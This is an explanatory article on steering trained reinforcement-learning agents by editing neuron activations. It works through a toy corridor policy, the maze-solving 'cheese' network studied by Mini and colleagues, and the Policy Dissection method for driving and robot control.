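# Controlling a trained agent through one neuron or several: the limits of single-unit edits and what multi-unit control requires

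## What does it mean to control a trained agent through its neurons?

Activation editing changes what a trained neural network does by altering the numbers its neurons compute while it runs. The network's weights, which were set during training, stay the same. Most work on the technique concerns language models, but it also applies to agents, which are programs that observe a situation, act, and then observe the result, such as game players or the controllers of flying robots. The smallest edit changes one neuron. Larger edits change many neurons at once, and how much control the extra neurons add is an open question.

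One reason for such control is that agents sometimes learn the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned to reach a coin in a fixed position. When the coin is somewhere else, such an agent may still navigate competently but head for the wrong place, so the aim is to change its destination and keep its skills. Another reason is that people's requirements change after training. A robot that learned to reach its goal fast may later have to move cautiously around people, and its operator may not want to retrain it.

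### A policy small enough to follow by hand

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes actions that lead to more reward more likely. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) introduces ForageWorld, a survival game built for studying agents. The agent sees a 9-by-11 window of a 96-by-96 world and its own bodily state. At each step it gets a reward of 0.1, plus 0.1 for each of health, food, drink and energy that is above 5, minus 0.1 for each that is below 5.

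Training produces a policy: a function, here a neural network, that maps an observation to a probability for every available action. Take an agent in a corridor that can step left or right. It observes two numbers between 0 and 1, the nearness of food on its left (L) and on its right (R). Its network has one layer of three units, or neurons, each of which outputs a single number, its activation:

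- A = max(0, 2L)
- B = max(0, 3L − 1)
- C = max(0, 2R)

The score for stepping left is A + B, and the score for stepping right is 2C. The network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With food on the right only (L = 0, R = 1), the activations are 0, 0 and 2, the scores are 0 and 4, and the agent steps left with probability 0.02. Bigger policies repeat the same operation in each layer, multiplying the previous activations by weights, adding a constant (the bias), and replacing anything negative with zero.

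### Four ways to edit an activation

An activation edit changes a layer's outputs before the next layer receives them. The examples below show what each of the four kinds of edit does to the corridor agent when the food is on its right.

| Edit | A, B, C afterwards | Probability of left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 2 | 0.02 |
| Overwrite A with 6 | 6, 0, 2 | 0.88 |
| Add 6 to A | 6, 0, 2 | 0.88 |
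| Zero C | 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| Swap in all three from a run with food on the left | 2, 2, 0 | 0.98 |

Overwriting and adding give the same result here only because A was 0. When food is close by on both sides, A starts at 2, so adding 6 raises it to 8, while overwriting sets it to 6 whatever the agent observes. A steering vector is a fixed pattern added across many units, scaled by a chosen strength.

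Setting a unit to zero switches it off neutrally in the corridor, because zero there means "no food on this side". But zero is generally an arbitrary value for a network, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, and many researchers use the unit's average activation instead. Swapping in an activation from another input also avoids the problem, since the value comes from a real run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend swapping for its precision too, because swapping activations between two inputs that differ in only one respect changes that respect and holds the rest steady. For an agent, the two inputs might be the same maze with the goal in different places.

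Retraining changes the weights. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, writes that swapping an activation alters one computation, whereas editing a weight alters the parameters behind every computation. But an activation edit can be equivalent to a parameter edit. Adding 6 to A at every step is the same as adding 6 to the bias of the "left" score, and Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, describe their added vectors as a kind of custom bias. The practical difference is that someone can remove the activation edit at any step and recover the original policy exactly.

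Retraining can also damage existing skills. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, retrained a drone-navigation policy to fly in formation. The formation error fell from 0.280 to 0.199, but the share of drones that safely reached their goals also fell, from 99.7% to 89.0%. Activation edits are not always the better tool, though. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a study of an agent in a two-dimensional Minecraft-like game, reports little success at redirecting the agent through its internal representations. Retraining a small subset of the weights, however, identified parameters that determine which rewards the agent pursues.

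### What "one unit" means, and how many dials an edit has

In a fully connected layer, where every unit receives every output of the previous layer, each unit is one neuron and outputs one number. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" in this sense, for any single coordinate of a layer's output.

In networks that process images, "one unit" is ambiguous. These networks apply the same small filter at every position of the image, and the results form a grid of activations called a channel. One layer of the maze-solving network that Mini and colleagues studied has 128 channels of 16 by 16 positions, or 32,768 activations in total. Editing "one unit" of that layer could mean editing a whole channel of 256 activations or a single activation at one position in a channel. A position in a channel often corresponds to a place in the image, so editing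 one activation can single out a place, which shifting the whole channel cannot do.

Editing more units also doesn't necessarily give an operator more control over the edit. Suppose an operator adds s to A, s to B and −s to C in the corridor agent. The edit changes three units, but the operator can choose only one number, s. From the starting activations (0, 0, 2), s = 1 gives (1, 1, 1), s = 2 gives (2, 2, 0), and every other value of s gives a point on the same straight line. No value of s gives (2, 0, 1). If the operator can choose a separate number for each unit, the edit has three independent controls and can produce any combination of activations.

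Adding more dials does not always give more control over behaviour. In the corridor agent, only the gap between the two scores matters. One dial can set that gap to any value, so the other two add nothing. With three possible actions there would be two gaps to set, and a second dial would become useful. When more layers follow the edit, even more dials can be useful.

An edit can change many neurons but have only one independent control. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a University of Cape Town master's thesis, describes adding the same number to every activation in one layer of a key-collecting agent. Unedited, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. With 4.8 added to every activation, it went for the green key first 94% of the time. No setting at that layer made it go for the red key first more than 52% of the time.

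The count can also depend on when one takes it. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) uses feedback on the agent's behaviour to compute a steering vector of 32 numbers for a small gridworld policy. The method can adjust all 32 numbers while fitting the vector, but afterwards the operator can adjust only the vector's strength.

### Sufficient units and necessary units

A unit is sufficient for a behaviour if setting its activation to the right value causes the behaviour when it would not otherwise occur. It is necessary if removing its normal activation stops the behaviour, and a unit can easily meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

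When there is food on the corridor agent's left, units A and B are both 2, and the agent steps left with probability 0.98. Setting either unit alone to zero lowers that probability only to 0.88, so neither unit is necessary. When there is no food, the agent is equally likely to go either way, and setting either unit alone to 2 raises the probability of stepping left to 0.88. Khemais proves that this can happen in a general model of such networks, with cases in which swapping any single component flips the decision but deleting any single component does not.

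Heimersheim and Nanda also describe the opposite arrangement, in which a later unit switches on only when two earlier units are both active. Each earlier unit is then necessary but not sufficient.

This affects which units to edit. Inducing a behaviour requires a unit, or a set of units, sufficient to produce it. Zeroing units one at a time and keeping those that break something would miss both A and B, because each can produce the behaviour without the other. To remove a behaviour, an editor has to disable every unit that can produce it alone. This kind of redundancy also occurs in trained networks, such as the maze-solving network, which tracks its goal in eleven channels.

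"Sufficient" also has a stricter meaning. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) test whether chosen components are sufficient by replacing everything outside them with reference values and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. The looser meaning is the relevant one for control, because an edit to a running agent leaves the rest of the network working.

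### Mixed units, and edits that respond

Each corridor unit has one function, but many real units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that reacts to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. The usual explanation, which *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies to robot policies, is that a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes several quantities and each quantity spreads over several coordinates.

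A sparse autoencoder is a second network that is meant to undo the mixing. It converts a layer's activations into a longer list of features, nearly all of them zero at any time, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Its training penalises both rebuilding errors and the total size of the features. Changing one feature and rebuilding usually changes many units together, in fixed proportions. However, the features may not be real parts of the computation, and Barez and colleagues warn that many may play no causal role.

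Edits can also be open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop edit, such as "add 6 to A", is fixed in advance. A closed-loop edit changes from step to step in response to the agent and its surroundings. For example, Das and colleagues trained a small additional policy that picks two numbers for each chosen feature at every step, one to multiply the feature by and one to add to it.

### What counts as control

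An edit to an agent's neurons counts as control if it changes the behaviour as intended, keeps the agent competent, spares its other behaviour, and does all this in environments that were not used to choose the edit. A change in behaviour alone is not enough, since random damage can cause one. Knowing how the network works does not guarantee control either, and Barez and colleagues caution that even a mechanism with good causal evidence behind it may not give reliable control of the behaviour.

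The drone experiments show why the intended change and competence need separate measurements. In one task, the drones had to stay out of sight of surveillance cameras. A version of the edit that could only add to features cut the count of camera sightings from about 3,597 per episode to 1,261, but the share of flights without a collision fell from 99.1% to 45.8%. The full version, which could also multiply features, cut the count to 1,151 and kept 96.5% of flights free of collisions. *Latent Activation Editing* (2025), an earlier method for drones, ran into a related problem when edits changed the activations concerned with the robot's own motion. The robot then attempted manoeuvres that it could not physically fly.

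Barez and colleagues measure how well an edit spares other behaviour with a specificity score, which is the size of the edit's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on the target and on a chosen set of other behaviours. If an edit shifts the target by 0.6 and two other behaviours by 0.3 and 0.1, it scores 0.6. The score's weakness is that side effects on behaviours outside the chosen set do not lower it.

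A broader measure is the action KL, which compares the action probabilities before and after the edit. It is the sum, over all actions, of the original probability times the logarithm of the ratio of original to edited probability. Overwriting A with 6 gives an action KL of 2.0 when the corridor agent has food on its right, and 0.05 when the food is on its left, where it was already going left. The measure doesn't distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones, so it is a fair test of whether an edit spares other behaviour only over observations where the behaviour should stay the same.

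The last test needs data set aside from the start. Working with a chess policy, Poupart and colleagues fitted each edit on 40 puzzles, chose its strength on others, and measured the result on a third group used for neither. Otherwise an edit can look good by luck, because a search over enough units and strengths will turn up something that works in the few environments tested. This risk grows with the number of units, since three units allow seven different sets to edit and 128 channels allow more than 10^38.

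## How far can a single edited activation redirect a maze-solving agent?

Mini and colleagues studied a maze-solving network that controls a simulated mouse looking for cheese. By changing one of the 32,768 activations in one layer, they could often send the mouse to a part of the maze they had chosen, though some places were much harder to reach than others. They also tried editing eleven activations at once, which allows a direct comparison with single edits.

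### A mouse with two destinations

Langosco and colleagues trained the network for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional (image-filtering) layers. At each step it receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the whole maze and assigns a probability to each of five actions: up, down, left, right and staying still. It has no memory of earlier steps. Training lasted 200 million steps and used 100,000 randomly generated mazes. The mouse started at the bottom left, and the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 squares.

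When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to the top-right corner instead. This is goal misgeneralization, the same failure as in the coin-seeking agent. Mini and colleagues examined 5,239 runs in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a point they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in about 71% of these runs.

Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would fetch the cheese: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The mouse was less likely to fetch the cheese as any of the three grew. It is strange that the choice apparently depends partly on the straight-line distance from the decision square, since the mouse has to walk along the corridors.

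Heading for the corner would not have earned full reward in training either, because a mouse that reaches the 5×5 region still has to find the cheese inside it, as Mini and colleagues point out in the discussion of their forum post. So the network learned several tendencies, rather than one wrong goal that happened to fit the training mazes, and the layout of the maze affects which one prevails. An edit that imitates cheese has to compete with the tendency to head for the corner, just as real cheese does.

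### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The edits apply to the network's 128-channel layer, about halfway through. The team moved the cheese around a maze, inspected each channel, and found eleven whose activations moved with it. In channel 55, for example, the activation is about 0.6 where the cheese is and usually about −0.2 elsewhere. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) describes another network with channels that represent places, in this case the planned route of an agent playing Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

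A channel can follow the cheese without affecting where the mouse goes, so the team ran a swap test. In each of 200 mazes, they replaced the eleven channels' activations with ones recorded in a different maze, then checked whether the most probable action at the decision square had changed. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same position in both mazes, but should often change the action when the positions differ.

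The most probable action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different position and in 11% when it was in the same one. We would expect the first figure to be well below 100%, because the new position may lie down the same branch of the maze and because the mouse sometimes ignores the cheese. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry some information about things other than the cheese's position.

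A second test in the paper's appendix gave weaker results. It measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes and included eleven other randomly chosen channels as controls.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same position | Cheese in a random position |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

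Only the cheese-tracking channels were more disruptive to swap when the cheese had moved. But swapping them disrupted behaviour more than swapping random channels even when the cheese had not moved, which would be unexpected if they carried only its position. Mini and colleagues suggest they may have picked channels with unusually large effects on behaviour in general. They also note that an average over all squares can hide large changes at a few pivotal ones. The 200-maze test measures changes at those pivotal squares, but it has no random-channel control.

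### Setting one activation to +5.5

To send the mouse somewhere, the operator picks a target square and finds the matching position in channel 55. The game grid is 25 by 25 and the channel is 16 by 16, so each activation covers about one and a half squares in each direction, and some neighbouring squares share an activation. The network processes the picture as usual up to the edited layer, where the operator's code overwrites the chosen activation with +5.5. The remaining layers then compute the action probabilities from the altered channel. The code writes the same value in the same place at every step, so the edit is open-loop.

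The value is about nine times what real cheese produces in this channel. The team chose it by trying a range of values on a single maze. They also tried setting every other activation in the channel to −0.2 while keeping the high value at the target. This redirected the mouse about as well, which suggests that the effect comes mostly from the one high activation. The main side effect was a slightly weaker attraction to the real cheese.

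The mouse often, but not always, ignored the cheese and went to the target. Redirection worked more reliably towards the upper right than elsewhere. When the team applied the same edits to other mazes, the mouse's most probable path sometimes didn't change. When a reader of the forum post asked about the largest mazes, Alexander Turner, one of Mini's colleagues, guessed that editing about eleven activations could send the mouse to the top left 50% of the time and to the bottom right 14% of the time. Turner had not run the statistics.

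In the same discussion, Turner and a reader disagreed about what the edit changes. The reader argued that channel 55 probably just encodes where the cheese is, so the edit would change the agent's information but not its goal. Turner replied that a motive has to be made of simple mechanical parts at some level, and that "cheese-seeking" here means having a circuit that draws the mouse to wherever the cheese is marked. The reader also worried that false information would not reliably steer a more capable agent, because its complicated plans might change unpredictably. Turner agreed that this kind of redirection is not a practical way to control very advanced AI.

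### Scoring a redirected mouse

To measure how well an edit redirects the mouse, Mini and colleagues use the normalized path probability. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest path leads from the start to any target. If that path has t steps, and the policy gives the correct action at each step the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₜ, the score is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

The score is the geometric mean of the step probabilities. Suppose that on a three-step path, the edited policy assigns the correct action a probability of 0.9, then 0.8, then 0.3. The product of these, 0.216, is the chance that the mouse walks straight to the target, and the score is the cube root of that product, 0.6. Taking the root stops long paths from scoring badly merely because they are long.

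The score differs from a success rate. A mouse that stands still half the time and otherwise always steps the right way is certain to arrive, but it scores only 0.5. A mouse that picks among the five actions at random scores 0.2 for every target. Even without an edit, a mouse that heads for the top-right corner scores well for every target square along its route, because it doesn't have to stop at the target.

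### One edit against eleven

For the main comparison, the team removed the cheese from each maze and targeted every open square in turn. On 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one activation in channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited one in each of the eleven channels. They also tested the seven of these eleven that they call the effective channels.

| Edit | Value written to each | Sum of values | Euclidean length | Average score, 13×13 mazes |
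|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 55 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.647 |
| Seven effective channels | 2.3 | 16.1 | 6.1 | plotted between the other two |
| All eleven channels | 1.0 | 11.0 | 3.3 | 0.695 |

The 0.048 gain applies to each step, so it compounds along a path. If every step of a ten-step path had the average probability, the agent would have a 1.3% chance of walking straight to the target with the single edit and a 2.6% chance with all eleven.

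It is harder to tell how much either edit improves on no edit. Appendix D defines a baseline, the same score for the unedited policy, but the paper only maps it square by square and does not give its average. Some of the 0.647 must come from squares the mouse would pass on its usual route to the corner. The appendix also plots the ratio of edited to unedited scores for the seven-channel edit. This ratio stays above 1 however far the target is from the usual route, so the edit helps even with remote targets.

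Even so, scores drop sharply as targets get farther from the route between the start and the top-right corner. With the seven-channel edit, the average is around 0.9 for targets on that route and below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away from it. Scores also fall as mazes get bigger, although the team's first impression from watching individual mazes was that the mouse was easier to redirect in larger ones. The average may be lower in large mazes because it counts every square, and more of those squares are far from the usual route.

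The team tuned the strength of the one-channel and eleven-channel edits separately, which is reasonable if the question is which edit works best, but it leaves their sizes unmatched. The eleven-channel edit is twice as big as the single edit by the sum of the values written, but about 40% smaller by Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares). The team also didn't match the edits by action KL or any other measure of how far they shift the policy overall, so the better score could have come with either more or less disruption elsewhere.

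Mini and colleagues report that editing more channels worked better than editing one, even when the single edit was larger. This is decent evidence that the single edit was not just too weak, and that the extra channels contribute something that a stronger edit to channel 55 does not.

Comparing the single edit with the eleven-activation edit changes the number of edited units but not the number of independent controls, so it is not evidence about independent controls. All eleven activations get the same value, at positions that match the same target, so the operator still chooses only one target and one strength.

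Moving the real cheese to the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-tracking mechanisms outside the eleven channels. That may well be right, but the edits may also have done worse because they poorly imitate what cheese produces in those channels. Real cheese in the middle of the picture can affect up to 100 of the 256 activations in a single channel, whereas the edit sets one. A better test would copy all eleven channels in full from a run with the cheese at the target, and score the result in the same way. The team did copy whole channels like this, but they present the outcomes as pictures of individual mazes. When the copied activations came from a run with the cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually went towards the top right anyway.

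### Two vectors that each work in one direction

Before finding channel 55, the team used a less precise method. They ran the network on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, keeping the mouse at its starting square, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. This gave the cheese vector, a steering vector of 32,768 numbers, which they added to the layer's activations at every step with strength α.

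With α = −1, the edit at the starting square gives exactly the activations of a maze without cheese. Once the mouse moves, the original activations change while the vector stays the same, so the match is no longer exact.

Subtracting the cheese vector cut the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03 over 100 mazes. This drop was not just due to damage, because adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent instead. Adding the cheese vector (α = +1) did not make the mouse seek the cheese more.

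The team proposes that the vector affects whether the network detects cheese at one particular place. On this account, subtracting the vector hides the cheese, and adding it fails because the network has already detected cheese there. If the vector instead controlled how much the mouse is drawn to cheese in general, adding it should have worked too. The team's explanation also implies that a vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in nearly the same position, and the team found this to be true, with a tolerance of about two squares. In many mazes the edited mouse also behaved as if the cheese were absent, but in a few it did not, so the explanation is incomplete.

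In *Maze-solving agents*, Turner describes a second vector with the opposite limitation. He altered a maze so that its top-right reachable square was higher up, then subtracted the original maze's activations from those of the altered one. Adding this top-right vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Unlike the cheese vector, it often worked in mazes with different layouts, although vectors from small mazes could produce strange routes in larger ones. Scaling the vector up sometimes strengthened the effect and sometimes made little difference, but scaling it up too far made the action probabilities nonsensical.

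A commenter on Turner's post similarly suggested that adding this vector creates the illusion of a path to the corner, whereas subtracting it removes a path that the network had not detected anyway. The corridor agent shows how subtraction can have no effect. When there is no food on the left, unit A is already at zero, and lowering its input leaves it there because the network replaces negative values with zero. Another commenter was less convinced and argued that if the vector also carried some general attraction to the corner, subtracting it should still have an effect.

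The asymmetry matters because a strength setting seems to work in both directions. Someone who had only tried subtracting the cheese vector could easily conclude that they had found a general control for cheese-seeking, when they had only found a way to switch it off. Turner did find an exception in a sister network, trained with the cheese in the top-right 6×6 squares, where adding the cheese vector increased cheese-seeking in one maze.

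The two vectors also work together. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector makes the mouse both ignore the cheese and head further into the corner. This gives an operator two strengths to adjust independently, each useful in one direction, while the eleven-channel edit has only one.

### How redundant are the channels?

When the team set all of channel 55 to zero in dozens of mazes, the mouse became only slightly less drawn to the cheese. The channel can redirect the mouse, but the mouse doesn't need it to find cheese, much like units A and B in the corridor agent. Zeroing it leaves at least ten other channels that still track the cheese. The cheese vector probably succeeds where zeroing channel 55 fails because it changes the whole layer.

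Later layers are redundant too. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* examines channel 121 in the last convolutional layer of the same network. This channel is normally highly active when the path to the cheese leads up. In a sample of large mazes with the cheese outside the region where it appeared in training, the mouse still went up in 95% of the cases where the channel was high, and usually missed the cheese. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, editing this one channel raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. But in one maze, the mouse still went to the cheese after 16 of the layer's most important channels were set to zero. The post describes this test as rough because some of those channels never come near zero in normal running.

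The eleven cheese-tracking channels differ somewhat in their effects. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, while channel 42 seems to matter only in certain parts of the maze. Mini and colleagues suspect that each channel triggers cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. The small gain from editing all eleven is consistent with effects that overlap a good deal but not completely. If so, giving every channel the same strength is probably not ideal, since a value that suits channel 55 may be wrong for channel 42. The experiments never adjusted each channel's strength separately, and doing so might produce a score higher than 0.695.

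## Can one neuron per movement steer a robot or a car?

Mini and colleagues could find channel 55 by eye because its activations form a picture of the maze. Many policies for robots and cars contain no such pictures. They process a list of measurements, such as speeds and joint angles, in fully connected layers, where a neuron's position has no spatial meaning. *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2022) proposed Policy Dissection, a method that automatically picks one neuron in such a policy for each aspect of the agent's movement, such as its speed, heading or height. A person can then overwrite those neurons from a keyboard while the agent runs.

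In simulation, people used the method to steer cars around obstacles and to make a two-legged robot crouch, jump and do backflips, although the robot had been trained only to move forward. Single neurons were enough for the simpler movements, but the harder ones took two or three. The experiments don't show whether the neurons the method picks are better than others.

### Matching neurons to movements

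The idea comes from neuroscience. Researchers electrically stimulated different areas of the motor cortex in primates and evoked meaningful body movements. This let them map which area produced which movement. Li and colleagues build the same kind of map for a neural network.

They run the trained policy for five episodes and record every neuron's activation at every step, along with movement variables such as forward speed or yaw (the direction the body faces). Then they compare the frequencies at which the neurons and the variables fluctuate. A walking robot's height, for example, may bob with each stride while its heading drifts slowly. They hypothesize that the neuron driving a variable fluctuates at the same frequencies as that variable.

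To compare frequencies, they cut each recording into overlapping windows of 64 steps, with a new window starting every 16 steps. A Fourier transform then gives the strength of the signal's oscillation at each frequency within each window. The result is a spectrogram, a grid of numbers with windows along one side and frequencies along the other. The neuron m for a movement variable s is the one whose spectrogram is closest to the variable's, on average:

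m = argmin over z of (1/N) × Σ ‖SG(z) − SG(s)‖

Here z is the recorded activity of a candidate neuron, SG is the spectrogram of a recording, N is the number of episodes, and the sum Σ runs over those episodes. The double bars mean the distance between two grids, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching cells. "Argmin" means the candidate with the smallest average distance. The main driving policy has two layers of 256 neurons, so there are 512 candidates.

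A spectrogram ignores where a signal is in its cycle, so a neuron that peaks when the car is fastest can match speed as well as one that peaks when the car is slowest. This is deliberate, because either neuron could control the speed, though in opposite directions.

The formula always returns a neuron, even if none has much to do with the variable. Li and colleagues assume that every variable has a neuron of its own, and they set no minimum quality for a match.

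The formula also compares the signals' raw strength, so it can favor an inactive neuron over one that oscillates at the right frequency. Suppose the speed oscillates at a single frequency with amplitude 1. The numbers in a spectrogram grow with the square of the amplitude, so a neuron that oscillates at the same frequency with amplitude 2 gets a 4 where the speed gets a 1, a distance of 3. A neuron stuck at zero is only 1 away, so the formula ranks it as the closer match. Rescaling all the signals beforehand would fix this, but the paper doesn't mention doing so.

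A more basic worry is that a match is only a correlation. The driving policy receives the car's own speed as an input, so a neuron that only relays that input would match speed very well. Lowering such a neuron's activation might even make the car accelerate, because the later layers would compute as though the car were moving slowly. Finding out what the neuron does requires overwriting its activation and watching how the car responds.

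### Choosing the sign and size of the edit

The value written to the neuron is v = c × ρ, where ρ gives the direction of the edit and c its size. To get ρ, the team finds the frequency at which the movement variable oscillates most strongly. (The formula that Li and colleagues printed in the conference version picks the frequency at which the neuron and the variable differ most, and a later version corrects it.) They then measure how far apart the neuron and the variable are in their cycles at that frequency, and average this phase difference, p, over all windows and episodes. The direction is

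ρ = 1 − |2p| / π

If the two rise and fall together, p is 0 and ρ is 1, so a positive value should increase the variable. If one rises as the other falls, p is π and ρ is −1, so a positive value should decrease it.

This rule does not fit well with the team's account of what the neuron does. They model its value as setting the variable's rate of change, so holding the speed neuron at a fixed value is like holding down a pedal. But the rate of change of an oscillation runs a quarter of a cycle ahead of the oscillation. A neuron that behaved exactly as the model assumes would therefore have p = π/2, which makes ρ zero, and the formula would give zero whatever the size c.

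In practice this may matter little, because Li and colleagues usually choose c by trying several values and watching the agent, so they would soon notice a useless value or a wrong sign. A PID controller, a standard feedback rule, can also set c automatically based on the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) later applied one to between one and ten neurons of a robot model in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*.

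When a person presses a key, the chosen neurons hold their values until the person presses another key or a preset time runs out.

### Driving in unfamiliar traffic

The driving tests used MetaDrive, a simulator in which the policy controls steering, acceleration and braking. Li and colleagues trained policies on 50 maps with about two other cars each and no obstacles. They then tested the policies on 20 new maps with about six cars each, plus traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. Each collision adds 1 to an episode's cost, and an episode counts as a success if the car reaches its destination.

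Two neurons were enough to brake and steer the car. One tracked the car's speed, and setting that neuron to a negative value made the car brake while staying in its lane. The other tracked the car's distance from one side of the road, and it could steer the car in either direction because moving away from one side means moving towards the other.

Five licensed drivers took part. In some runs they could trigger the neurons, and in others they could take over the steering and throttle by hand for as long as they wanted. The table gives averages per episode for policies trained with two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and SAC.

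| Driver | Steps of human input | Cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 405.57 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| PPO policy alone | none | 3.37 | 0.75 |
| PPO, person takes over by hand | 30.58 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| PPO, person triggers neurons | 2.55 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| SAC policy alone | none | 5.75 | 0.75 |
| SAC, person takes over by hand | 26.52 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| SAC, person triggers neurons | 2.85 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

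When a person triggered the neurons, the PPO policy reached its destination on about 19 of the 20 maps, up from about 15, and collisions almost disappeared. The person saw the obstacle, decided when to act and chose between braking and changing lanes, so the gain in unfamiliar traffic came from the person and the edit together.

In the runs with manual takeover, a person who could occasionally take the wheel already raised the PPO policy's success rate to 0.92 and cut its cost to 0.32. So most of the improvement probably came from a competent driver stepping in, regardless of how the driver did it.

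The clearest benefit of triggering neurons was less work for the driver. Human input fell from about 31 steps per episode to fewer than three, because one key press starts a manoeuvre that the policy carries out itself. This count excludes watching the road, which the driver presumably did for the whole episode. Triggering neurons led to fewer collisions than manual takeover with the PPO policy, but more with the SAC policy.

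The team also tried a six-layer PPO policy and one with a different activation function. When people triggered neurons, the two policies succeeded in 90% and 88% of episodes, respectively. The paper gives no scores for either policy driving alone, so it is unclear how much the edits helped.

The experiment does fairly well by the standard of testing an edit in environments not used to choose it, because the policy had never seen the 20 maps. However, the paper doesn't specify which maps the team used to tune the sizes of the edits.

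### A robot that could not see

The second test used a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. Li and colleagues trained its policy to move forward as fast as possible over bumpy ground, using only the body's orientation and the angles and torques of its 12 joints as input. They then put the robot among scattered trees, which it could not detect.

Without steering, the robot covered an average distance of 6.55. When people steered it through neurons matched to speed and turning, it covered 16.94. A different policy, which had a depth camera and was trained in the forest itself, covered 18.64. That policy's results varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 6.45), so the difference between 16.94 and 18.64 is little evidence that it performed better.

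This result again came from the person and the edits together, because the person had to see for the robot. But the edits contributed more than they did in the car, because a person can turn a steering wheel but can't make a robot walk by setting 12 joints by hand at every step. The policy also had no input for "turn left", so without the edits the person would have had no practical way to help.

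Stopping the robot was harder than turning it. Slowing down sharply could tip it forward, so the team also overwrote a neuron matched to pitch, the body's forward or backward tilt. Some participants found the robot harder to work with than the car because they had not thought about how the ground would affect its posture. Telling the robot to stop while it was walking down a small slope could make it roll or flip over.

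Experiments on drones show that an edit that interferes with balance can cause many more collisions. In *Latent Activation Editing*, replacing all 30 activations in one layer of a drone policy raised collisions from 5,623 to 67,951 over 2,600 test set-ups. Editing only the activations that described neighbours and obstacles, and leaving those that described the drone's own motion unchanged, cut collisions to 583. Policy Dissection, by contrast, deliberately edits neurons tied to the robot's own movement, but it overwrites very few of them, which may be why the robot usually stays upright.

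### Following a heading without a person

Li and colleagues also tested steering by an automatic controller instead of a person. They trained a policy for another four-legged robot, ANYmal, to turn at a commanded rate. Normally, a PID controller compares the robot's heading with the target heading and sets the command accordingly. For the test, they fixed the command at zero and had the PID controller set the value of the neuron matched to yaw rate instead. The robot followed the target heading about as precisely as before, but responded slightly more slowly when the target changed.

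This is the paper's best evidence that one neuron can give fine control, because no human judgement could make up for a crude edit. But the PID controller's feedback could still make up for one. The controller keeps correcting until the error shrinks, so the neuron only has to push the robot in roughly the right direction by roughly the right amount.

The policy had also learned to turn at a requested rate on command, so the matched neuron may lie on the network's path from the command to the legs. A policy that had learned only to go forward, like the one in the A1, might be harder to steer precisely.

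### Behaviours that took several neurons

Policy Dissection assigns one neuron to each movement variable, but many behaviours involve more than one variable. The paper's appendix lists what the team overwrote for each behaviour. The table shows a selection, including examples from Cassie, a two-legged robot, and two simple simulated walkers.

| Agent | Behaviour | Variables whose neurons the team overwrote |
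|---|---|---|
| Car | Brake | Speed |
| Car | Change lane | Distance to one side of the road |
| Ant (simple walker) | Spin | Yaw rate |
| Ant | Move sideways | Sideways speed, heading |
| A1 | Stop | Forward speed, pitch |
| BipedalWalker (simple walker) | Front flip | Upward speed, pitch |
| Cassie | Crouch or stand on tiptoe | Height |
| Cassie | Jump | Knee torque, forward speed |
| Cassie | Backflip | Height, pitch, knee force |

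In the backflip, each neuron helps the robot rise, rotate or push off with its knees. Li and colleagues add that the two knees may push with different force, which would make the robot roll sideways, and that overwriting a fourth neuron, matched to roll, could cancel this. That neuron would correct a side effect of the others, as the pitch neuron does when the A1 stops. The team also had to set by hand when the edit ended, because otherwise Cassie would keep doing backflips.

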